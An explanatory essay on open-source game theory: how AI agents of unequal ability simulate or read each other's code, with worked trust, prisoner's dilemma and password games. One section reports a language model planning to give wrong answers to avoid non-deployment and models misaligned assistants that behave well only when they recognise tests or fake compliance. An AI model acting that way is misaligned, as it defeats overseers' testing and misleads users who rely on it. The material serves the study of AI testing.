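# AI agents of unequal ability that read each other's code

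## How programs can read each other, and what it means for one to be more capable

Open-source game theory studies situations in which the players can inspect each other's inner workings before they act. The players are usually computer programs that read each other's source code. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gave the field this name and applied the same mathematics to companies that read each other's bylaws. AI is the main reason for the current interest. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in episode *49* of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that two people cannot hand over their brains for examination, but two organisations that deploy AI systems can hand over the code. His example was a charity that publishes the program that decides its donations.

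Disclosure means showing the other party the code that will decide one's actions. It is mutual if both parties do it and one-way if only one does. Much of the theory assumes that both parties read equally well. When they do not, the stronger party is the one with more of whatever ability matters in that case.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the program game

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, pictured two programmers who decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each does best by keeping its own disk closed while the other's is open. The payoffs, with the first player's number first, are:

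| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players follow this reasoning, each gets 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its choice alone. Each player's security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does, is also 1.

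In Tennenholtz's program games, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. A computer runs each program with the other's text as input, and the outputs are the players' actions. The payoffs are the same as in the original game. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would do better by submitting a different one. The game needs a rule to ensure that every program yields an action. Tennenholtz used a programming language without loops, in which every program stops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) allows a default action, such as defecting, to stand in for the output of a program that never stops. A program must also be able to refer to its own text, either by receiving a copy or by containing code that reproduces it.

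A copy-matching program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects if they differ. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described this program in the 1980s. If both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player receives 3. If one player submits a different program instead, the copy-matcher defects, and the player who switched gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. A player who switches therefore loses at least 2 points, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

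In the ordinary game, a player who switched to defection got 5 because the other player's action stayed the same. In the program game, the switch shows up in the program's text, and the other program's action depends on that text. However, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium even though each can read the other, since neither player can get more than 1 by changing its program alone.

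Even a very weak party could use copy-matching to try to protect itself against a very strong one, because comparing two texts letter by letter takes almost no skill. But copy-matching is fragile in practice. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program is enough to make two programs defect on each other, even if both programmers want to cooperate. The same happens if one programmer writes "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" and the other writes "if they are equal, cooperate, else defect". The parties therefore have to agree on an exact text in advance. A program could instead carry a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody would then have to do all the reasoning about whom to trust beforehand.

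A text that both parties agree on can also contain unequal terms. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium exists for every combination of strategies that gives each player at least the payoff the others can hold it to, which in the prisoner's dilemma is again 1. In one such combination, one player always cooperates and averages 1.5, while the other cooperates half the time and averages 4. Both players can submit the same text because Tennenholtz's general program checks which player it is acting for and picks the action accordingly. A weaker party that copies a long program from a stronger one can check that the two texts match without noticing that it has agreed to an average payoff of 1.5.

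### Simulation and proof

Programs can avoid the fragility of copy-matching by basing their actions on what the other program does instead of how it is written. They can find out what it does by simulation or by proof. In simulation, one party (the simulator) runs the code of another (the simulated player), with the simulator's own code as input, to see which action comes out. The simulation cost is what the simulator pays for the run, in the same units as the payoffs. In proof, a party reasons by logical steps from the other's code to a statement such as "this program cooperates with me", without running the code.

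Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer simulation to proof because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run one. The two methods overlap, since a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the program does on that input, as Duclaux and colleagues observe. But a proof search can give up and fall back on a default action, while a simulation may never return anything.

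Two programs that naively simulate each other can run forever. Suppose program A runs program B on A's code and copies the answer, and B does the same with A. A runs B, which runs a second copy of A, which runs a second copy of B, and so on, so no copy ever returns an action. If the rules treat a program that never stops as a defector, both players end with 1, the payoff they would have had with no disclosure.

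One-way simulation does not lead to an infinite regress. If A runs B and B's code contains no instruction to run A, B returns an action and A replies to it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games of this kind, in which one player can give up some payoff to learn exactly what the other will do and then plays its best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, this ability does not help the players cooperate. The simulator's best reply is to defect whatever the other player does, so a simulated player who expects this will defect too. Cooperation between copy-matchers requires each program's action to respond to the other's code, which is impossible when one of them cannot read the other.

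A small amount of randomness can stop two programs from simulating each other forever. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. If that probability is 5 per cent and two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 19 runs on average. The last copy cooperates, and each copy above it does the same, up to the real program. A player who submits a program that always defects against this one gets 5 in one game out of twenty and 1 in the others, an average of 1.2, which is much less than the 3 they would get by submitting the same program. The method is of little use to a party without the computing time to run the other's code many times.

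Simulation also depends on the shared code being the code that actually runs. Kovařík and colleagues note that the other party might supply fake code, or change the code after sharing it. The simulated program must also be unable to tell a test from the real interaction, because otherwise it could behave well in tests and differently in the real interaction. The researchers expect this condition to become harder to meet as AI agents become more capable.

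### Four abilities

"More capable" can mean several things in these games, and an advantage in one does not bring the others with it.

**Predicting the other.** A party can predict the other if it can learn the other's action before choosing its own. In the model of Kovařík and colleagues, the prediction is perfect and covers even the outcome of the simulated player's random choices. The simulation cost in effect measures how strong this ability is. Above a certain cost the simulator never simulates, so the game is the same as before, and below zero it always simulates. A party can predict well without understanding the other's code, because running a program reveals its action even to someone who can't make sense of the code. Prediction is the deciding ability when a client can test an AI assistant before trusting it, when a partner can predict a password, and when two parties divide a sum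 and one can foresee the other's demand.

A more capable program can hold longer strategies in memory, which matters when the same players meet many times. A common model of a player with limited memory is the finite automaton, a program with a fixed number of internal states that picks an action based on its current state and then moves to another state. Two states are enough to repeat whatever the other player did in the previous round, but counting a hundred rounds and defecting in the final one takes more. Economists studied how memory bounds affect cooperation before the concept of program equilibrium existed, and Tennenholtz credits that work with first tying game theory closely to computer science.

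**Searching for longer proofs.** A program's proof budget is the length of the longest proof it will search for before giving up. Critch and colleagues illustrate its effect with a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Its opponent has a single instruction, to defect. With a budget of 10 characters, the program finds no proof, because proving even this obvious fact takes more than 10 characters. It therefore cooperates, and with the payoffs above it gets 0 and its opponent gets 5. With a budget of a billion characters, it finds the proof, defects and gets 1. The opponent's code is the same in both games and fully visible. Proof budgets also determine the outcome when two programs search for proofs about each other. In that case, programs that cooperate only if they find a proof that the other will cooperate can do so without falling into the regress.

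**Understanding unfamiliar code** is the ability to work out what a program written by someone else will do, including in situations where nobody has run it. Simulation cannot fully replace this ability, because each run shows only one response to one input. Critch and colleagues mention "spaghetti code", which is so tangled that a proof-searching program cannot analyse it efficiently. A program that cooperates only when it can verify cooperation will defect against such code, however good its writer's intentions. A stronger party may therefore lose by writing code that the weaker one cannot follow. Comprehension is the ability that matters when language models read and write each other's strategies, when agents read public contract code on blockchains, and when a weak checker examines a strong author's code.

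A party that receives code but understands none of it is in much the same position as one that receives nothing. Duclaux and colleagues describe the states in between with a model in which a program receives a probability distribution over the programs the other player might have submitted, instead of the program itself. If that distribution is the same whatever the other player submits, the players are back in the ordinary game. In their experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, more cooperation could be sustained in equilibrium when transparency was higher. But they varied how much the environment reveals, not how well the reader reads, so applying the result to a weak reader is an extrapolation.

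### Exploited or believed

One common intuition is that a weaker party that lets a stronger one read it will be exploited. This is right when the players' interests are directly opposed. In a guessing game from Kovařík and colleagues, each player picks a whole number from 1 to some limit. If the numbers match, the second player pays the first player 1. Otherwise, the first player pays the second 1. With a limit of 10 and no prediction, the first player wins one time in ten and loses 0.8 per game on average. If it can read the second player for free, it wins every game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the ability to simulate the other player never leaves the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off.

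The opposite intuition is that the party who is open to reading gains, because its word becomes credible. A commitment is an action that a player fixes in advance in a way the other party can see and cannot change, and a player whose code the other can read is able to make one. Kovařík and colleagues show the effect in a small game, with the reader's payoff first:

| | Other player picks left | Other player picks right |
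|---|---|---|
| Reader picks up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Reader picks down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the reader can't see the other player's program, the other player picks left, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the reader does. The reader's best response is down, so the reader gets 2 and the other player gets 1. If the reader can see the program before choosing, the other player can submit one that picks right. The reader's best response is then up, which gives the reader 1 and the other player 2. The ability to read therefore leaves the reader one point worse off and the other player one point better off. The old equilibrium survives alongside the new one if reading is free, but only the new one remains if somebody pays the reader to read.

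## A client who can test an AI assistant before trusting it

One party's commitment can also benefit the party that reads it, when the reader has to decide whether to trust the other party. The main example in Kovařík and colleagues' work on simulation is such a case. Alice has 100,000 dollars in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a profit of 50,000 dollars, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to defect, in which case it pretends to malfunction and takes all 150,000 dollars. If Alice turns down the offer, neither side gains or loses anything.

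If Alice cannot inspect the assistant, she should expect it to defect, because once she hands over her money, Bobble gets 150,000 dollars if the assistant defects and 25,000 if it cooperates. She would hand over the money only if she thought the chance of defection was below one in five, since she gains 25,000 dollars if the assistant cooperates and loses 100,000 if it defects. In every equilibrium the assistant defects at least that often and Alice walks away. Both sides get nothing, although both would prefer 25,000 dollars each.

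### Adding a test

To win Alice's trust, Bobble shares part of the assistant's code. She can now pay a programmer 7,000 dollars to run the assistant in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it cannot touch real money, and find out whether it will cooperate. What she does after the test is obvious: she hands over the money if the assistant cooperated and walks away if it defected. Testing is therefore one more action that she can choose, alongside trusting blindly and walking away. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

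| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice tests, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice always tested, Bobble would always make the assistant cooperate. But then Alice could save 7,000 dollars by skipping the test, and if she always skipped it, Bobble would do better with an assistant that defects. So no pair of fixed choices in which Alice hands over her money is stable. There is, however, a stable pair in which both sides randomise. A player randomises only between options that are equally good for it, so each side's probabilities must make the other side's options equally good.

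Let *d* be the probability that the assistant defects. In thousands of dollars, blind trust gives Alice an average of 25 × (1 − *d*) − 100 × *d*, which is 25 − 125*d*. Testing gives her 18 × (1 − *d*) − 7 × *d*, which is 18 − 25*d*. The two are equal when 100*d* = 7, so the assistant defects with probability 7/100. The test costs 7,000 dollars and saves Alice 100,000 whenever it exposes a defector, so it breaks even if the assistant defects 7 times in 100. At that rate, either choice gives her 16,250 dollars on average, which is better than walking away.

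Bobble gets $25,000 from a cooperative assistant whether or not Alice tests it. A defecting assistant brings in $150,000 if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she tests it. The two kinds of assistant are equally good for Bobble if Alice trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6. She therefore tests with probability 5/6, and Bobble gets $25,000 on average.

With these probabilities, Alice loses her savings in just over 1 per cent of cases. In about 6 per cent the test exposes a defector and she declines the deal, and in the rest she deals with an assistant that cooperates. The two sides together gain 41,250 dollars out of a possible 50,000. Testing fees account for about 5,830 dollars of the shortfall, and deals that fall through for the other 2,920. Alice bears the whole shortfall, since Bobble gets as much as it would if she always trusted the assistant and it always cooperated.

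The old equilibrium remains. If Alice believes that the assistant defects at least 72 per cent of the time, she expects to be worse off testing it than walking away, so she walks away. Bobble then has nothing to gain from a better assistant, because she never finds out about it. Showing her the code makes a good outcome possible, but each side must still expect the other to do its part.

### What a test is worth

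Kovařík and colleagues extend any two-player game in the same way, letting the simulator simulate the other player as one extra action. The other player does not know whether the simulator has done so.

They measure the benefit of this action by its value of information, which is the average payoff the simulator would get if it always knew the other player's action in advance, minus the payoff from its best choice without that knowledge. For Alice, the value depends on how often the assistant defects. If it never defects or always defects, a test gives her no useful information. If it defects less than one time in five, she would otherwise trust it without testing, so the test is worth 100,000 dollars times the probability of defection. If it defects more often than that, she would otherwise walk away, so the test is worth 25,000 dollars times the probability that the assistant cooperates.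 The value peaks at 20,000 dollars, when the assistant defects exactly one time in five.

A player who simulates some of the time but not always must find the value of information exactly equal to the cost. If the value were lower, the player would never pay, and if it were higher, the player would always pay. This gives a quick way to solve Alice's game for any price of a test:

| Cost of a test (dollars) | Assistant defects | Alice tests | Alice gains (dollars) | Bobble gains (dollars) |
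|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | 23,750 | 25,000 |
| 7,000 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | 16,250 | 25,000 |
| 15,000 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | 6,250 | 25,000 |
| more than 20,000 | 20% or more | never | 0 | 0 |

Alice doesn't test more often when tests get cheaper. Her testing rate has to keep Bobble, the assistant, indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble doesn't pay for the tests. Instead, Bobble defects less often, because a cheaper test is worth buying at a lower rate of defection and Alice has to stay indifferent about testing. Similarly, in models of crime and policing, if inspections become more attractive to the police, criminals commit fewer crimes and the police inspect as often as before.

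Kovařík and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Every game has a finite number of simulation costs, called breakpoints, at which the character of an equilibrium can change. Between consecutive breakpoints, the simulator's strategy stays the same as the cost changes, while the simulated player's strategy changes linearly with the cost. Alice's testing rate does depend on how much Bobble could gain by stealing. If she had 200,000 dollars in savings and the profit stayed at 50,000, theft would bring Bobble 250,000 dollars, and she would have to test nine times in ten.

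The table also shows when Bobble benefits from writing clear code. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) observes that the simulated side can often influence the cost of simulation. It can obscure its design to make analysis harder, or simplify the design and even pay for the analysis. As long as a test costs Alice less than 20,000 dollars, Bobble earns the same whatever the price, so it has little direct reason to make the test cheaper, and Alice gets all the benefit of readable code. Above 20,000 dollars, Bobble loses everything it could have earned, so the company also suffers when a client finds its code too hard to understand.

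Bobble has a stronger reason to cut the price of testing below zero. If somebody pays Alice to test, she always tests, and the equilibrium in which she walks away disappears. Bobble then always makes the assistant cooperate. The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is in a similar position, because a driver will rescue him from the desert only if the driver foresees that he will pay once they reach town. Kovařík and colleagues describe this puzzle as a variant of the trust game in which the driver always predicts. Alice can choose not to predict, and her temptation to save the fee leaves room for defection.

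Paying Alice to test the assistant may not work in practice. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues doubt that the cost of testing could reach zero, because she would be tempted to test carelessly and keep part of the money. She would learn little about the assistant from a careless test.

### When cheap tests help both sides

Alice's game belongs to a class that Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games. Suppose the player whose code is open could commit to an action in advance, and the other player could see this and choose the best reply. The game is a generalised trust game if this always leaves both players better off than any equilibrium of the original game. In Alice's case, Bobble would commit to cooperating and she would trust the assistant, so each would get 25,000 dollars instead of nothing.

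The theorem is that in every such game, a low enough simulation cost creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation. Its one technical condition is that whenever the simulator has several equally good replies to an action, they all give the simulated player the same payoff.

The proof follows the pattern of Alice's game. The simulated player mostly plays the action it would most like to commit to, but occasionally deviates to a more tempting one. A more tempting action must exist, because otherwise the good outcome would already be an equilibrium without simulation. The simulator sometimes trusts the other player and sometimes simulates it, just often enough that deviating brings no advantage. The probability of deviating is proportional to the simulation cost, so as that cost falls towards zero, both players' payoffs approach what they would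 get with full commitment.

The class leaves out games with any other obstacle to cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the simulator is also tempted to defect. Alice has no such temptation, because her best response to a cooperative assistant is to trust it. Simulation also fails in some games because the code reveals something the simulated player needs to keep secret, and in others the ability to simulate harms the simulator, as in the small commitment game where the reader ended up a point worse off. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for games in general, it is computationally hard to decide whether simulation can give both players at least as much as every equilibrium of the original game, which means that no known method is fast on all large games. However, if simulation takes little from the simulator's payoff and no two payoffs coincide, the time needed to find all the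 equilibria grows only in proportion to the size of the payoff table.

Economists had reasons to doubt that commitment keeps its value when it costs something to observe. Morgan and Vardy (2013) showed that in many standard games, including models of firms that compete on quantity or price, even a small observation cost leaves both players with the same payoffs as if the first mover's action were invisible. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) explains why. If the first mover always does the same thing in equilibrium, the second mover learns nothing by looking and so does not look, which leaves the first mover with no reason to honour the commitment. The same reasoning applies to Alice's game if neither side can randomise, since the only equilibrium left is the one in which she walks away. In the theorem, occasional defection gives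 the simulator a reason to keep looking.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that real observers are never completely certain about the other party's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so looking almost always has some value. The same is true for Alice. Suppose one company in ten would always steal from her, and she cannot tell which. A test would then be worth 10,000 dollars to her, more than it costs, so she would test every time. The other nine companies would always cooperate, because her test would catch a defecting assistant. She would gain 15,500 dollars on average, a little less than before, but she would now have a reason to test even if the other nine never cheated. Morgan and Vardy likewise find that commitment regains its value if the players sometimes make mistakes.

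### If the company reads Alice

Now suppose instead that Bobble can read the program that decides for Alice, and she cannot read or test the assistant. If Bobble sees that she will hand over her money, its best reply is to have the assistant take it. If it sees that she will walk away, its choice makes no difference. Alice can work out, without reading any code, that trusting would cost her 100,000 dollars, so she walks away and both sides get nothing.

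Being able to read Alice's program does not help Bobble, the assistant, in this game. Bobble's behaviour matters only if she hands over the money, and then it prefers to defect, so it would choose the same program without having read hers. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues make the same point about a similar trust game, which is equivalent to one where the client moves first and the other side sees the move before replying. The client still walks away. Alice refuses to deal because she cannot predict Bobble, so Bobble would earn nothing even if it could foresee her every choice.

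Disclosure helps here if the party that has to trust can read the other's code, even if that party is weaker in every other way. Alice may know nothing about investment, and the assistant may be far better than her at managing money. She only needs to be able to run the assistant and see the result for less than 20,000 dollars. A company that offers to study her decision program in detail but keeps its own closed gives her no reason to trust it.

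The payoffs change again if each side can read the other. Suppose Alice can test the assistant, and Bobble can see in advance how often she will test but not which cases she will pick. She can then commit to a testing rate slightly above 5/6. Bobble does better with an assistant that always cooperates, and Alice gains about 19,170 dollars on average, compared with 16,250 if Bobble has to guess. Even if Bobble can see exactly when she will test, she can test every time and gain 18,000 dollars. If she wants to save on tests, she should publish her testing rate but keep her choice of cases secret, because the assistant would defect in any case Bobble could see she would skip.

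### What the test has to show

These results hold only if Alice tests the same code that will manage her money, the assistant cannot tell the test from the real job, and the test reveals the assistant's exact action. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that a test no longer helps in this kind of trust game if the assistant can use randomness that Alice cannot foresee.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) likens an AI system that recognises a test to the diesel cars in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which had software that switched to a cleaner mode when it detected an emissions test. The paper also reproduces the reasoning of Claude 3.7, a language model, during a test of its knowledge of biology. The model's instructions implied that a high score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers,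 then concluded that this was probably a test of whether it would cheat, and answered correctly. Because the model made that choice after recognising the test, a tester could not infer from it how the model would behave when it did not think it was being tested.

In one worked example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. The example starts with an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write code with security holes. A naive tester might assume that a misaligned assistant writes bad code 1 per cent of the time, whether or not it is being tested. On that assumption, passing all the tests lowers the chance that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that can always recognise a test will write good code during the tests and bad code afterwards, so passing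 them is no evidence about how it will behave in use.

If the assistant cannot tell tests from real use, defecting more often makes it more likely to be caught. Suppose it gains nothing from writing good code and must choose a single probability of defecting for every task. Its best choice is then to defect about once in 1,000 tasks. The tests catch it about 63 per cent of the time, and if it gets through, it writes about 10 pieces of bad code in 10,000 uses. This is much less reassuring than the naive estimate, but the tests still catch most misaligned assistants and force the rest to behave well nearly all the time.

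The same formula applies to Alice's assistant if its random choices differ from run to run. If an honest job is worth a fraction *u* of a theft and the client runs *N* tests, the assistant's best probability of defecting is 1 − *N* / ((1 − *u*)(*N* + 1)), or zero if that is negative. For Bobble, *u* is 25/150, or 1/6, so the assistant would defect 40 per cent of the time with one test, 20 per cent with two, 10 per cent with three, 4 per cent with four, and never with five or more. Repeated tests can make up for some of what Alice loses when one test does not reveal the exact action. But at 7,000 dollars each, five tests would cost more than her whole share of the profit, so this works only if later runs are much cheaper than the first. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) contains a similar model in which the tester can run several tests in a row. In that model, even an agent that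 prefers to misbehave acts well most of the time, if not always.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues consider an AI that usually can't tell whether it is in a test but occasionally sees proof that it is in real use. For example, an assistant like Alice's might receive a confirmation from a live bank that no sandbox could produce. If such proof is likely enough to turn up in real use, a misaligned system's best strategy is to behave well until it sees the proof and only then defect, so it will pass any number of tests. If telltale signs instead appear mainly in tests, their absence suggests that the situation is real. The system may then defect during a test that looks real, and running more tests makes catching it more likely. A client with limited money may therefore gain more from a realistic sandbox than from more tests.

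Alice also has to recognise a defection. In the trust game this is easy, because the assistant either returns her money or takes it. A real assistant could skim small amounts through fees or bad trades that look like honest mistakes. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues model this as an additional action, pretending, which the tester cannot distinguish from full compliance. A misaligned system would then never choose to comply, because pretending is just as safe and benefits it more. If Alice cannot understand what she sees when she runs the code, she can pay for a perfect simulation and still trust an assistant that steals from her.

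## A partner who can predict your password

A client who tests an AI assistant wants to learn whether it will cooperate, and an honest company has no reason to hide that from her. But running a program can also reveal choices that its owner needs to keep secret. In the number-guessing game of Kovařík and colleagues, the outcome depends only on whether one player guesses the other's secret number. With numbers from 1 to 10, free prediction raises the guesser's average payoff from −0.8 to 1.

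Penalizing the guesser for each prediction protects the other player only if the penalty is above 1.8, the amount by which prediction raises the guesser's average. With a penalty of 1.5, the guesser still predicts every time and ends up with −0.5, slightly better than it does by guessing blind, while the other player still loses 1. Above 1.8, the guesser goes back to guessing blind.

In any zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, gaining the ability to predict cannot lower a player's payoff, because the player can ignore the predictions and play as before. It also cannot raise the other player's payoff. Even without predictions, the best reply to the other player's general pattern of play holds that player to its old payoff or less. A predictor can choose the best reply to each exact action, which is at least as bad for the other player.

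A player whose move can be predicted cannot overcome this disadvantage by offering payments either. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) uses the example of matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 if two coins match and the other wins 1 if they differ. Both average 0 if they choose at random. A player who has to show its coin first loses 1, and promising the opponent payments for certain outcomes does not help, because every payment comes out of the promiser's own winnings.

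### A joint project that prediction destroys

Prediction can also destroy a deal that both sides want. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, one player, here called Alice, invites the other, Bob, to join her in a start-up. Alice, the stronger party, may be able to predict Bob, but he cannot predict her. If he accepts, the business succeeds and each earns 100. Bob puts his profit in a savings account protected by a four-letter password. Alice can then leave the account alone or make one guess at the password.

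| What Alice does | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the account alone | 100 | 100 |
| Guesses correctly | 200 | −10 |
| Guesses wrongly | −999 | 123 |

The −10 is what Bob loses by not spending his time on something else. A wrong guess sends Alice to prison, and Bob enjoys seeing her caught, which accounts for his extra 23. If he turns the project down, both get 0.

There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so Alice would almost certainly lose 999 by guessing blindly. Guessing pays better than leaving the account alone only if she is at least about 92 per cent sure of the password. If she can't predict it, Bob therefore accepts and his money is safe.

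If Alice can run the program that picks Bob's password, the threat of prison no longer deters her, because she never guesses wrongly. She gets 200 minus the simulation cost if she steals and 100 if she is honest, so she does better by stealing whenever the simulation cost is below 100, the amount in the account. Bob can work this out, so he declines the project, since accepting would leave him with −10 instead of 0. Alice then gets nothing, though she would have earned 100 from the project if she had been unable to predict him.

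In the formal model, Bob still sometimes accepts the project, because Alice has to decide whether to simulate before she knows if he will. If he always declined, she would not pay for a simulation, and then he could safely accept. In equilibrium, Bob accepts with probability *c*/100, where *c* is the simulation cost, and Alice simulates 10 times in 11. Bob's average payoff is 0, the same as if he had declined. Alice's is *c*, up to a maximum of 100, so she earns less when simulating Bob costs her less.

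Bob can also protect himself by keeping less in the account than a simulation costs. If a simulation costs 50 and he leaves only 40 in the account, Alice has no reason to steal it. This stops working if her simulations become cheaper than his balance, and he may not know when they do.

### A price between free and prohibitive

Both sides do best in the joint project if prediction takes too much compute to be worth using, but in the trust game with the AI assistant they do best if it takes little. Kovařík and colleagues combine the two situations in a game where neither extreme works.

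Alice first decides whether to deal with Bob. If she does, Bob chooses between the joint project and a guessing game with so many numbers that a blind guess is practically always wrong. In the game, Alice loses 150 to Bob if she guesses wrong and wins 150 from him if she guesses right. Either player can walk out, which leaves both with 0.

Without prediction, Bob would choose the guessing game, because he would get 150 from it and 100 from the joint project. Alice expects this and walks out. With free prediction, Bob would lose 150 in the guessing game and 10 in the joint project, so he walks out. Alice and Bob each get 0 in both cases.

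Now suppose a simulation costs *c* = 101. Alice could steal only 100 in the joint project, so simulating Bob just to steal from him isn't worthwhile. But a prediction is worth 300 to her in the guessing game. Bob then chooses the joint project almost every time, and Alice usually trusts him without simulating him. Both randomise, for the same reason as the client and the assistant. Alice simulates 5 times in 19, which makes Bob's two options equally good. Bob picks the guessing game with probability (*c* − 100)/200, which makes simulating and trusting equally good for Alice.

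| Cost of a simulation | Bob picks the guessing game | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never (he walks out) | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.5% | 98.75 | 71 |
| 140 | 20% | 50 | 71 |
| 170 | 35% | 12.50 | 71 |
| more than 180 | Alice walks out | 0 | 0 |

These figures follow from the payoffs in the example, but they differ slightly from the published ones. Kovařík and colleagues give a probability of 1/400 for the guessing game at a cost of 101, but the payoffs give 1/200. They also put Alice's simulation rate at 1/4 and Bob's average at 75, which would be right if Bob ended up with 0 instead of −10 when robbed.

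Both players profit only if a simulation costs between 100 and 180. Below 100 Alice would steal from Bob, and above 180 she cannot afford to protect herself from him. If Bob controls access to his code, he can charge a fee for each run that brings the total cost into this range. The right fee varies by deal, depending on what the agent reading the code could steal and what it fears. Bob earns the same anywhere in this range, while Alice prefers the lowest cost that still makes theft pointless.

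A heavier penalty for cheating would help Bob as well. If he lost 460 instead of 150 whenever Alice caught him in the guessing game, she would need to simulate only one time in ten to keep him honest. She would then rob him less often, and his average would rise from 71 to 89.

Bob could instead limit how much each reader observes. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) analyses a player whose opponent sees only a limited number of samples of its behaviour. In a zero-sum example, the observed player does better than it would if the opponent knew its strategy exactly. In a non-zero-sum example, the opponent's uncertainty always hurts the observed player, because its commitment is less clear. Limiting observation therefore helps a party that has something to hide but hurts one that wants the reader to believe it.

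### Showing the strategy but hiding the coin flips

Price is a crude way to limit disclosure, because it makes Bob's harmless intentions as hard to check as his password. A more precise way is to show Alice the program that picks the password, and have the program draw the password at random after she has read it. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues study this arrangement, in which the reader learns the other party's mixed strategy (the probability of each of its actions) but cannot predict which action it will take.

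Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difference. Suppose Bob sends a robot that picks each move with probability one third, using a random number generator that Alice can't predict. If she simulates it, she learns only that the three moves are equally likely, which does not help her. Suppose Bob instead chooses at random between a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Each move is still equally likely, but now Alice can simulate the robot he sends and win every time. Bob is safe only if the random draw happens after her last chance to read his code.

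There is a similar distinction in the theory of commitment. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) describes being able to commit to a distribution over actions as an even stronger advantage than being able to commit to a single action. In matching pennies, a player who openly commits to heads or tails loses 1, while one who openly commits to a fair coin toss averages 0.

If the random draw is hidden from Alice, the joint project still goes ahead, because she can learn only that each of the 456,976 passwords is equally likely and so leaves the account alone. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove more generally that when randomness is hidden, every equilibrium of the game without simulation remains an equilibrium once simulation is allowed. An agent that already expects the correct probabilities would use resources to read its partner's code and learn nothing new.

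A password stage can be added to any two-player game in which either player can opt out. Bob's earnings above the opt-out payoff go into a protected account, and Alice may try to guess the password. A wrong guess loses her twice what a correct one would gain, so three possible passwords are enough to deter her from guessing at random. If she can predict which password Bob will randomly pick, and simulating him lowers her payoff only slightly, Bob almost always opts out. If she can't predict it, every equilibrium of the original game is still available. In one such game, both players do better than they would without simulation when the randomness is hidden, but worse when prediction is exact.

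### What hidden randomness does to trust

The randomness that protects Bob's password can also protect him when he cheats. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues show this in a trust game much like the one with the AI assistant. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it 100,000 dollars. It can then cooperate, so that they split a profit of 40,000 dollars equally, or defect and keep her money. She can pay 2,000 dollars to learn the probability that it will cooperate.

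Suppose Bob is about to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, since Alice would still trust it after checking. The same is true of 98 per cent, and so on down. At 85 per cent, Alice's average profit from trusting the robot only just covers the cost of the check. But Bob can go lower still, because once she has paid for the check, she will trust any robot that gives her a positive average profit from then on. That means any robot that cooperates more than 100/120, or 83.3 per cent, of the time. Bob therefore sends one that cooperates just above that rate. Alice makes almost nothing by trusting it and has spent 2,000 dollars on the check, so she would have been better off not checking. Since she won't check, Bob has no reason to send a robot that cooperates, and she walks away.

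The theorem covers every game in which Bob, the simulated player, sees Alice's choice before acting. Bob can then steer Alice toward one choice by treating her badly after any other, and he can limit her payoff from that choice to what she could have guaranteed herself anyway. She gains nothing from simulating him, so in these games simulation with hidden randomness never creates an equilibrium that is better for both.

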